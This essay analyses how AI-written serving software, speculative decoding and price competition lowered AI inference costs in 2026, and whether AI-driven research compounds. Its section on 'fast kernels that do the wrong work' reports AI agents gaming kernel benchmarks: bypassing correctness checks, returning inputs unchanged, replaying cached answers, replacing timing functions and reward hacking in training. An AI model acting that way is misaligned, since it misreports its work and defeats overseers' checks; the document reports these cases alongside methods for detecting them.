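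3. The software accepts the draft tokens from left to right until it rejects one.
4. The main model supplies one more token, either a replacement for the rejected one or, if it accepted them all, the next token.

If the main model gives a token at least as high a probability as the draft model did, the software keeps it. If the draft model gave it 50% and the main model gives it 40%, the software keeps it 40 ÷ 50, or 80%, of the time. After a rejection, the software draws a replacement from the tokens that the main model considers more likely than the draft model did. Leviathan and his co-authors proved that this produces tokens with exactly the same probabilities as the main model working alone, so a bad draft model can waste time but can't make the answers worse.

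To work out the gain, let a be the chance that the software accepts a draft token, and assume that this chance is the same at every position, whatever came before. Each pass produces one token for certain, the one from step 4. The first draft token adds another with probability a. The second counts only if the software accepts both, which has probability a², and so on up to the last:

- expected tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

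With an acceptance rate of 80% and four draft tokens, the expected output is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.4096, or about 3.36 tokens per pass.

The draft model takes time too. If c is the time it needs for one token, as a fraction of one pass of the main model, a full round takes 1 + k × c passes' worth of time:

- speed-up = expected tokens per pass ÷ (1 + k × c)

When c = 5%, four draft tokens add 20% to the time, so the speed-up is 3.36 ÷ 1.2 = 2.8. The table shows how the result changes with each quantity.

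| Acceptance rate | Draft tokens | Draft cost per token | Tokens per pass | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 5% | 3.36 | 2.80 |
| 87% | 4 | 5% | 3.86 | 3.22 |
| 80% | 4 | 1% | 3.36 | 3.23 |
| 80% | 8 | 5% | 4.33 | 3.09 |
| 80% | 16 | 5% | 4.89 | 2.72 |
| 10% | 4 | 5% | 1.11 | 0.93 |

Lengthening the drafts helps up to a point, after which the extra tokens take more time to draft than they save, because the software rarely gets far enough to use them. A very poor draft model makes the system slower than using no draft model at all, as *Online Speculative Decoding* (2023) also points out.

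Real systems come fairly close to these figures. Leviathan and colleagues sped up an 11-billion-parameter model by 2.3 to 3.4 times with a 77-million-parameter draft model. The large model accepted 53% to 82% of drafted tokens, depending on the draft model, according to *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026). Even when the draft model was a simple table of which word tends to follow which, about 20% of its tokens were accepted on a translation task, enough for a 1.25-times speed-up.

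Sol worked on improving the draft model that runs alongside it. It varied the draft model's size, structure and features over hundreds of experiments, then launched the training and intervened when hardware failed or the training became unstable. This ranks above the Luna run on the earlier scale of involvement, because Sol chose the experiments as well as running them. However, the draft model is small, and success for this task has a simple definition.

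OpenAI's gain of more than 15% is relative to its previous draft model. In the example above, raising the acceptance rate from 80% to 87% would produce a gain that large, and so would cutting the draft model's time per token from 5% of a pass to 1%. OpenAI doesn't publish either number. Faster kernels might have contributed to the gain, because the draft model's relative time per token depends on the hardware and software as well as the models, as *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) notes.

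The formula also assumes that checking five tokens takes no longer than producing one. That holds while the chip is waiting for memory, but on a busy server arithmetic becomes the limit. In Pope's earlier example, that happens at about 480 requests if each submits five tokens, instead of 2,400. With four draft tokens, the main model processes five positions for every 3.36 tokens it produces, so each token takes about 49% more arithmetic.

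Long conversations are an exception, because so much of the time is spent reading their cached results. Speculative decoding reads the cache once for all five positions, which makes it well suited to agents. Erdil, whose model of inference costs accounts for such limits, estimated that an 80% acceptance rate would raise throughput by 66% for Llama 3 70B and double it for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, at the same cost per token. Both gains are smaller than the simple formula gives.

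OpenAI's two figures can't be added, because the 15% measures extra tokens and the 20% measures cost savings. If the new draft model lets the same chips generate 15% more tokens, each token costs 13% less to generate, but the cost of reading input stays the same. If generating output makes up half of the serving cost, the draft model saves 6.5% of the total. Combined with the 20% saving from kernels, that lowers the serving cost by about 25%, or by 30% if output makes up all of it. Both totals are far smaller than Luna's 80% price cut.

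### Why this work suits AI

The performance of serving software can be measured automatically. A program can time a new kernel within seconds and compare its output with the old kernel's, so an agent can try thousands of versions without a person reviewing each one.

AlphaEvolve searches for better programs by prompting Gemini to change existing ones. It uses a fast model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce fewer, better ones. An evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the best ones go into a database that supplies the starting points for the next round. In 2025 Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve had shortened kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

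A year later, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, it also found better rules for what to keep in a cache, work that had previously taken people months. Google has sold access to AlphaEvolve since July 2026. Klarna, a payments company, reports that the system went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks and doubled the speed of one of the company's largest training jobs.

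Customers have to supply a working program to start from and an evaluator. People therefore still decide what counts as better, which is the difficult part. The software company JetBrains, another customer, said, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

### Fast kernels that do the wrong work

An agent that searches for a high score can exploit gaps between the score and what its users want. In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced a system that it said wrote kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, the most widely used software library for AI. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 401* that some of the kernels were bogus. The system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI confirmed this and apologised in a statement that Hackster added to its article *Sakana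 AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

*KernelBench* (2025), a collection of 250 kernel problems, found that fewer than 15% of model-written kernels beat PyTorch. Newer models write far better kernels, but their scores still need checking. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5, when asked for a kernel that sets negative numbers to zero, wrote one that detected the size of the test input and returned it unchanged. The kernel passed the check because the test data contained no negative numbers, and it scored a speed-up of 374 times.

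Zhang's team, at Meta and Stanford, changed the test by running each kernel on extra inputs, including negative ones, and by switching on PyTorch's fast mode for matrix arithmetic, which the original comparison had left off. GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of the fall came from the fairer comparison with PyTorch's fast mode, rather than from the extra inputs exposing cheating.

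This is weaker evidence against OpenAI's claims than it looks. GPT-5.5 wrote five versions of each kernel without seeing any timing results, while Sol could presumably time its kernels and revise them. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems, and an engineer can keep the old kernel wherever the new one is slower. On problems that combine several operations, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged a speed-up of 1.63 in BF16, a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default. But OpenAI's own kernels were probably much harder to beat than PyTorch's.

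Agents that can measure their code's speed can also learn to cheat on the timing test. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA researchers ran agents on 235 kernel problems and flagged 14.5% of the submissions for cheating. Some agents saved the answer from the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs. Others replaced the timing function. In a subtler case, an agent recorded its work as a list of operations for the chip to replay, but left the kernel out of the recording. The first run calculated the right answer and passed the check, but the timed replays did nothing.

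Training a model to write kernels can teach it to cheat, because the training rewards speed. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of cheating that appeared during such training. In one, the model called the existing library routine and then passed the result through a custom kernel that only copied it. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 to write kernels, so it had reason to build tools for checking them at the same time.

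### Checking speed and correctness

Hardware limits provide one check on reported speedups, because a chip can't finish a task before it has done the arithmetic and moved the data. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives the example of a task with 137 billion operations and 96 megabytes of data on an H100. The arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds and the data transfer at least 0.029, so a kernel that appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds must have skipped some of the work. This check catches false speedups as large as 374-fold, but a false speedup of 30% will usually stay within the limit.

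To catch smaller deceptions, Lin and colleagues change the inputs and their memory addresses between runs, watch for hidden work and check that the timing functions haven't been altered. A language model also reads the code, and a person reviews any kernel before it becomes a new baseline.

Ordinary bugs need different checks. Many benchmarks run a kernel on inputs of one fixed size and accept it if the output is close enough to a reference. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted typical mistakes in nine kernels, all of which would still pass such a test. Running the kernels on random inputs of varied sizes and comparing their outputs with a high-precision reference exposed all nine and raised no false alarms on 15 correct kernels. Sarkar chose the bugs, so the result doesn't show how often real AI-written kernels contain them.

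Computers round decimal numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes to 1. Fast kernels often add numbers in a different order from the reference code, so testers have to accept small differences in output, and they can mistake a real error for rounding.

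FpSan, one of the tools OpenAI uses on Sol's kernels, removes the tolerance. Triton's *Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan)* explains that the tool replaces rounded arithmetic with arithmetic on whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. This arithmetic involves no rounding, so changing the order of a sum doesn't change the result. The outputs are useless as answers, but two kernels that perform the same algebra will produce identical outputs. If a kernel uses the wrong number somewhere, its output will usually differ.

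One of FpSan's developers explains the theory in cp4space's *Schanuel’s conjecture and the semantics of FPSan*. The guarantee covers addition, subtraction, multiplication and exponentials, which is enough for matrix multiplication and most of attention. For exponentials, it depends on Schanuel's conjecture in number theory, which mathematicians generally believe but had not proved when the post appeared in May 2026.

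FpSan doesn't measure speed, and it ignores rounding errors and infinities, so a kernel with the right algebra but too little precision can pass. It also needs good test data. Because it preserves the sign of each input, GPT-5.5's trick of returning the input unchanged would also pass FpSan if all the test inputs were positive. Its documentation recommends ordinary numerical tests for what it leaves out.

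Formal verification, which proves properties of a program for all inputs, could close some of these gaps. *ProofWright*, an automated verification system, proved 74% of a set of AI-written kernels free of certain memory and timing faults, taking about three minutes per kernel. It could prove correct output only for a simpler class of kernels, which handle each number separately.

Providers care about how the whole system performs. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs each kernel in real serving software and measures how long users wait for tokens and how accurate the model remains. If an agent has hidden work from a kernel's own timer, the result is a longer wait or lower accuracy. OpenAI says it also tests changes on the whole system, but it hasn't published the model's accuracy before and after Sol's rewrite.

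Whole-system tests also catch kernels that are correct and fast but use too much memory. Of the kernels that GPT-5.5 wrote for Zhang and colleagues, 28% raised peak memory use. On a full server, higher memory use leaves room for fewer requests in each batch, so even a faster kernel can raise the cost per token.

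## How far prices fell in 2026 and why

Between late June and the end of September 2026, the price of a long agent job fell by about 42% on Anthropic's Opus models, 73% on OpenAI's Sol models and 91% on its Luna models. OpenAI partly credited Sol's work on its serving software, but the largest price cut was much bigger than the savings the company reported.

### The price record

The last column of the table shows the cost of one agent session with 10 million cached tokens, 300,000 tokens of new input and 100,000 tokens of output. On Claude Opus 5, the cached tokens cost $5.00, the new input $1.50 and the output $2.50, or $9.00 in total. The dates and prices up to September come from Woolf, and the November prices come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

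| Date | Model | Input, per million | Cached input | Output | Agent session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 | $9.50 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6.00 | $1.90 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | $9.00 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | $0.38 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional price | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 | $7.20 |
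| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $0.25 | $50.00 | $10.50 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $18.00 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $5.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $3.60 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.18 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $2.60 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $10.40 |

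Much of the fall came from a lower cached rate. Claude Fable 5.1 had the same headline input and output prices as Fable 5, but its cached rate dropped from $1.00 to $0.25, which cut the cost of the session from $18.00 to $10.50.

The session's cost leaves out OpenAI's fee for storing text in the cache, which has been 1.25 times the input rate since GPT-5.6, according to the launch terms quoted by Willison. If all 300,000 new tokens were cached, the session would cost $9.88 on GPT-5.6 Sol at launch and $2.75 on GPT-6.1 Sol, a fall of 72%, compared with 73% without the fee. Keeping the text for 12 hours instead of 30 minutes doubles the fee, according to OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*.

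The example also assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, which makes it a poor guide to how rival models' costs compare. On that assumption, the session costs 71% more on GPT-6 Astra than on Fable 5.1. But Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that Astra matched Fable 5.1 on coding at about 60% of the cost per task, because it used fewer tokens than any other agent tested.

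Some of the new prices were temporary. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the August cut to GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, 20% on input and a third on output, as promotional and guaranteed only until 21 November. OpenAI later extended it to the end of November. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is due to double in price on 1 January 2027. An OpenAI spokesperson told Franzen that the prices of GPT-6 Sol and Luna were permanent.

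Each model also has several prices, depending on how long the customer will wait. In late November, GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens at the standard rate, $1 at the cheapest rate and $6 in "Ultrafast" mode, whose price will rise to $12 in March 2027. Faster service costs more to provide because fewer requests share each chip. The table uses standard rates throughout.

The cuts reduced what customers paid per token. Woolf cites data from Vercel, which routes its customers' requests to many different models. By October, the average cost per token there had fallen to 43.3% of its April level. That average also depends on which models customers chose, so a switch to cheaper ones would have lowered it somewhat even without price cuts.

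### What Sol's savings can explain

OpenAI's 80% cut to Luna's price is the best case to examine because Luna was already on sale, so OpenAI could not have saved money by switching customers to a smaller model.

Sol's two reported gains, 20% from faster kernels and 15% from a better draft model, lower serving cost by about 30% if they are separate and both apply to the whole bill. An 80% price cut leaves 20% of the old price. The remaining cut is therefore:

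- further reduction needed = 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.70 = about 71%

If output accounts for only half of the serving cost, the savings come to 25% and the further reduction needed is 73%.

OpenAI's other decisions that day also suggest that shared software savings did not set the prices. It cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%. It left Sol's price unchanged but offered customers a faster service, at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for twice the price. Terra's cut is about what the kernel savings would justify. The software may have helped some models more than others, but OpenAI published nothing to suggest that Luna gained four times as much as Terra.

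### Other ways to make Luna cheaper to run

Better load balancing also helped, but OpenAI didn't say by how much. If it saved another 17%, as the previous round of such work did, serving cost would fall to 58% of its old level, and the price would still have to fall by a further 65%.

OpenAI's engineers may have found a larger saving themselves. *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half* (Hess, 2026) relayed a report by the technology news site The Information on 1 July. If that halving came on top of the other savings, serving cost would drop to 29% of its old level. That would leave only a further 31% price cut to explain, which OpenAI could have covered by accepting a smaller margin.

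But the halving may include savings from some of the same work. Engineers often count a project's total savings from the day it began, and the savings from Sol's kernels could be part of that total. OpenAI may also have known about the halving when it chose Luna's launch price, which it announced on 26 June, five days before Hess's article. Any saving already built into that price can't explain a later cut.

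New chips are a better explanation for a fall over several years than for a single-day cut in July, though they could in principle account for the whole 80%. In the SemiAnalysis comparison, moving one model from H100 to GB200 chips cut its cost per token by 86%. OpenAI says it matches each workload to the systems that suit it best, but it hasn't said which chips ran Luna before and after the cut. A company also seems unlikely to price a new model without considering hardware due to arrive within five weeks.

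### A high starting price

The cut brought Luna to almost the same price as GPT-5.4 nano, an earlier small model from OpenAI. OpenAI's *API Pricing*, from when GPT-5.4 was the flagship, lists nano at $0.20 for input, $0.02 for cached input and $1.25 for output. Luna's new prices were the same except for output, which was five cents cheaper. Luna was a much stronger model than nano, and OpenAI may have tried charging more for it before deciding to compete for the same high-volume customers.

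Prices of the larger models had also risen before they fell. AI Model Matrix's *GPT-5.1* lists that model, released in November 2025, at $1.25 for input and $10 for output. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 and $15, and GPT-5.5 cost twice as much, at $5 and $30. The agent session would have cost $4.75 on GPT-5.4. It costs 45% less than that on GPT-6.1 Sol, and 73% less than on the two models in between. GPT-6.1 Sol still costs more than GPT-5.1 for input and the same for output.

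Over the year, the price per token of OpenAI's main model rose and then fell, ending no lower than it began. Customers got a far more capable model for the money, but part of the steep fall since June reversed increases from earlier in the year.

### Margins and rivals

A high launch price would have left OpenAI with room to cut. Luna's new price is 20% of its launch price, and Sol's savings reduced the cost of serving it by 30%. The new price therefore covers the serving cost if that cost was originally less than about 29% of the launch price (0.20 / 0.70). This means OpenAI could have made the whole cut without any other savings, and without selling at a loss, if its margin on Luna was above about 71% at launch.

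That is possible. At full list prices, DeepSeek's theoretical profit was 545% of its costs, a margin of about 85%. Erdil estimates that sellers of open-weight models charge less than twice the cost of renting the chips, which implies margins below 50%. If Luna's margin was that low, OpenAI must have found large savings elsewhere or accepted a loss.

Rivals gave OpenAI a reason to cut prices. Woolf notes that DeepSeek had released V4 Flash in April at $0.14 for input, $0.28 for output and $0.0028 for cached input. The agent session would cost about 10 cents at those prices. With Luna, it cost 19 times as much at launch and about four times as much after the cut. Woolf adds that, at its old price, Luna would have done worse than another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task.

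Luna soon faced stronger competition. In July, Artificial Analysis had put it at 51 points and $0.21 per task, which implies about four cents after the price cut. An updated V4 Flash dated 31 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement, scored 50 at roughly 2.8 cents, according to a chart that Willison described. The comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis often changes its tests, but it puts a cheap open-weight model close to Luna in both quality and cost.

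News coverage at the time also pointed to competition. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* noted that this cut came three weeks after launch, while price cuts often come months after, and that cheap Chinese open-weight models had pressured OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) described similar competition as the background to the August cut. That cut was explicitly temporary, which suggests a commercial offer more than a change in costs, since savings from better kernels would last longer than three months.

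Competitors can also raise prices. By September, DeepSeek was charging $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output on V4.1 Flash, and twice as much at peak hours, according to Franzen's comparison. GPT-6 Luna was cheaper on both, at $0.10 and $0.50. DeepSeek's peak rates show that the price of a token depends partly on how many idle chips the seller has at the time.

The September cuts are more likely to reflect lower costs, because they came with new models. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5" and that the price reflected this. OpenAI cited better caching and inference for GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The companies made their announcements about an hour apart on 22 September, so neither could have set its prices in response to the other's, although each may have expected the other to cut.

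A week later, OpenAI halved its cached rate to 5% of the input price, the same ratio Anthropic had introduced with Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* presents the cut as giving developers more room to run agents that reuse text. The cut came so soon after Anthropic's that it looks like a response. It may also have reflected a real drop in storage costs, and the price alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

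The most plausible explanation for the July cut is that Luna's launch price was well above its cost, software savings widened the gap, and competition from cheap rivals led OpenAI to give up most of that margin. Outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed, because OpenAI hasn't published Luna's serving cost before and after the cut, the chips it ran on, or a list of savings that counts each improvement once. The fall in prices is therefore weak evidence of how much AI-run engineering is worth. The 20% and 15% gains are better evidence, since they at least concern the engineering itself.

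### Whether the cheaper models were as good

Cutting the price of an existing model doesn't change what it can do, but GPT-6 Sol and Luna were new models, so buyers had to find out whether they were getting the same quality at half the price.

In OpenAI's own results, GPT-6 Sol scored 56.4% on Agents' Last Exam, up from 52.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol (*OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%*, 2026). OpenAI also said that the new Sol made about half as many factual mistakes as the old one in conversations where users had flagged errors.

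Independent testers found a much smaller improvement. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) puts GPT-6.1 Sol four points above GPT-6 Sol and five points above GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-6 Sol was only one point better than the model it replaced. Woolf called GPT-6 Sol "a dud performancewise", but it was still good value because it did about the same work for roughly half the price.

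| Model, highest effort | Score relative to GPT-5.6 Sol | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +1 | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +5 | $0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +6 | $3.26 |

The measured test costs fell about as much as the cost of the agent session. The session cost 50% less with GPT-6 Sol than with GPT-5.6 Sol at its promotional price, and the average test task cost 47% less. Moving to GPT-6.1 Sol, where only the cached rate changed, saved another 28% on the session and 31% on the tests, even though GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 10–30% more output than GPT-6 Sol.

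These figures can't be compared with the $1.04 per task that Artificial Analysis reported for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, because the firm later changed its tests. Sol's cost per task nearly doubled as a result, even though its token prices fell. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index again on 27 October, so scores and costs can be compared only within one version of the index.

The evidence on GPT-6 Luna is thinner and less favourable. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) reported that the only independent measurement at launch showed flat capability overall and a lower score for Luna than for its predecessor. OpenAI said that Luna, at higher effort settings, matched GPT-5.6 Sol on factual accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. These findings are compatible because a model can make fewer factual errors and still be worse at coding or long tasks. Luna's last halving in price may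 therefore have come with some loss of quality.

Anthropic seems to have cut its prices without reducing capability. Claude Opus 5.5 led the rebuilt index in October with 58 points, one ahead of GPT-6 Astra, whose token prices were two and a half times as high. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Sol had reached 57 points at an unchanged price. It matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, partly because the new models need fewer output tokens for demanding work, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* explains.

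### The longer trend

The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability was falling well before any model rewrote its company's kernels. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, published in February 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates "very roughly" that this cost falls by a factor of five to ten each year. OpenAI's report on Sol came out five months later.

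In one of its examples, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to answer roughly 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Token use fell 8.6-fold, but the cost fell only threefold because GPT-5.2's price per token was higher. A threefold fall in eight months equals about a fivefold fall in a year.

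Epoch AI attributes falling prices to several causes. Better training and distillation let smaller models match older, larger ones. Models also learn to reason in fewer words, serving software improves, and each generation of chips does more arithmetic per dollar. People did most of this work, with some help from AI systems such as Google's AlphaEvolve.

The rate of decline is uncertain. Benchmarks may overstate the ability of distilled models, which tend to do better on tests than in other work, and there may be a size below which no model can be a good general agent. Epoch AI also warns against relying on its earlier data on inference prices, because the data were probably distorted by models trained towards the tests and did not account for reasoning models, which write far more tokens.

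The trend applies to levels of capability that models have already reached, and the best available model can still become more expensive. In 2026, the cost per task of OpenAI's top model rose from $1.99 with GPT-5.6 Sol to $3.26 with GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI was replying to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had argued that reinforcement learning mainly helps models use longer outputs, so users would keep paying for the extra tokens every time. Epoch AI agreed that new abilities are expensive at first but expected the cost to fall quickly. Astra's history fits that expectation, since a cheaper model matched it within 75 days at about a seventh of the cost.

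Astra's fall was too brief to extrapolate to an annual rate. Continued for a year, it would amount to a factor of about 10,000. The eight days in July when near-frontier capability became two to three times cheaper, by Artificial Analysis' count, are also too short a period to extrapolate from. Several companies happened to release models in the same week, and an annual average would have to include quiet weeks too.

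OpenAI's claim that Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier at 6% of the cost covers a more useful period. That is a 17-fold fall in a year, well above Epoch AI's range, but it uses Luna's price after the 80% cut. At its launch price, Luna would have cost 30% as much as the older models, a 3.3-fold fall, which is below the range. Whether the trend appears to have sped up or slowed down therefore depends on whether the calculation uses the price from 30 July or 29 July, even though the model and chips were the same on both days.

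Sol's reported savings, a 30% cut in serving cost, are modest by this standard. The ordinary trend, a five- to tenfold decline a year, produces the same reduction in two to three months. A one-time saving of this size would hardly change the long-run rate. For the trend to become clearly faster, AI systems would have to keep finding such savings on top of what engineers and new chips already contribute.

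## Whether the gains compound

A company that lowers its serving cost per token by 20% gets 25% more tokens from the same chips, because 1 ÷ 0.8 is 1.25. A second 20% saving brings the total gain to 56% rather than 50%, because successive savings multiply. "Compounding" can mean just this multiplication, or that an improved system makes the next improvement easier to find.

OpenAI used both meanings within two days. In its engineering post of 29 July, it wrote that gains from routing, kernels and caching compound, meaning that they multiply. In its price announcement the next day, it said that better models were helping its staff find the next savings, "creating a tighter feedback loop". Unlike the multiplication, which is simple arithmetic, the feedback loop is a claim about how research will go.

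### The arithmetic of repeated savings

The table shows how much of the original cost remains in two cases. In the first, every round saves 20%. In the second, each round's saving is 0.7 times the previous one (20%, then 14%, then 9.8%).

| Rounds | Cost left, steady 20% savings | Cost left, shrinking savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 69% |
| 3 | 51% | 62% |
| 5 | 33% | 55% |
| 10 | 11% | 50% |
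| Endless | 0% | 49% |

With shrinking savings, the first three rounds bring most of the benefit, and the cost levels off near 49% however long the engineers continue.

Even the steady column doesn't require feedback, since people can keep finding 20% savings if they work hard enough. Feedback would show up in how long each round takes. If every round takes six months, ten rounds take five years. If the first takes six months and each later round takes 20% less time than the one before, ten rounds take about 27 months. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into 30 months, so a real process must reach some limit first.

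OpenAI's savings of 20% from kernels and 15% from the draft model came in one report, so they can't show whether savings grow or shrink in later rounds, or whether the rounds get faster. Judging that would require figures from several rounds, including the staff time and computing each one used.

### A model of research that speeds itself up

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into progress. For AI software, it is:

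- growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, the amount of useful work a company gets from a given set of chips. E is research effort, whether from people or AI agents. The constant k sets the overall speed.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress. It is usually lower, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the pace that the same effort produces.

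As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as a company can hire. If AI does the research on fixed hardware, E rises with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many agents. Putting A in place of E gives:

- growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

Progress therefore speeds up only if λ/β exceeds 1. At exactly 1, efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals. Below 1, efficiency still rises, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

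The size of the ratio also matters. In the table, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| β | λ/β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.0 | 9.7 months | 1.8 months | 4.7 years |
| 0.50 | 1.2 | 11.2 months | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.60 | 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
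| 0.75 | 0.8 | 13.3 months | 30.6 months | 16.7 years |

A ratio of 1.2 produces a self-reinforcing loop that would be barely noticeable during the second doubling, while a ratio of 2 would transform the industry within five years.

### Estimating the ratio

Researchers can estimate λ/β from history. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for years, the extra effort must have just made up for the harder ideas. In that case:

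- λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Suppose efficiency has doubled every 18 months and effort every 24. The ratio is 24 ÷ 18, or 1.33, and the loop would speed up. If a different measure of effort, such as spending, has doubled every 12 months, the ratio is 0.67 and the loop would slow down. Nobody has a full record of how many people worked on AI software over the years, how good they were or how many chips they had, so the answer depends heavily on the measure of effort.

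Eth and Davidson (2025) make the main published argument for a ratio above 1 in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought. They looked at how fast research effort has improved AI algorithms in the past and concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, even without additional chips. The evidence is not strong enough to show that it would.

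In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden model how far and how fast such a process would go. Besides the ratio, their model depends on the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, how far software can improve before reaching its limits, and a penalty for parallel work. The penalty matters because a thousand copies of one agent working at the same time will try many of the same things, whereas one researcher with a thousand times as long could learn from each attempt.

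Both Forethought papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI made in 2024, so the papers' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be. The historical data also come from years when both the number of researchers and their supply of chips were growing. Some of the progress attributed to research effort may therefore have come from the additional chips, which a company with fixed hardware would not have.

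### The speed-up at Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team looked for the loop directly, studying Anthropic's research for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. The team reviewed internal test results and data on staffing and computing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

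The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic could remove confidential material before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic cut most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders have to take the central conclusion largely on trust, although METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

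A company could double its pace once and then stay at the new rate, so a doubled pace doesn't prove that the gains compound. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos. He argues that the newer internal models rule this out, because including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This is some evidence that the pace is still increasing, but the change is small compared with the uncertainty.

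METR measured capability, which is only loosely connected to cost. Faster progress should eventually make cheap models better too, but that doesn't mean the cost of running a given model is falling twice as fast.

### Where the savings go

The growth model assumes that more efficient software leads to more research, but a company can also use the savings to cut prices, raise profit or serve more customers. OpenAI's engineers wrote that demand was growing faster than capacity, and that their main aim was to serve more tokens on the same hardware. OpenAI then cut prices. Little of the savings seems to have gone directly into research.

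More efficient software can increase agent labour much more if a company uses the freed chips to run research agents. Imagine a company with 100 chips, of which 90 serve customers and 10 run research agents. New software cuts the chip time needed for each token by 20%. If the company keeps the same division, its agents produce 25% more. If it keeps serving the same customer demand, that takes only 72 chips, and the other 28 can run agents. Those 28 chips do as much work as 35 did with the old software, so the company gets three and a half times as much agent labour as before.

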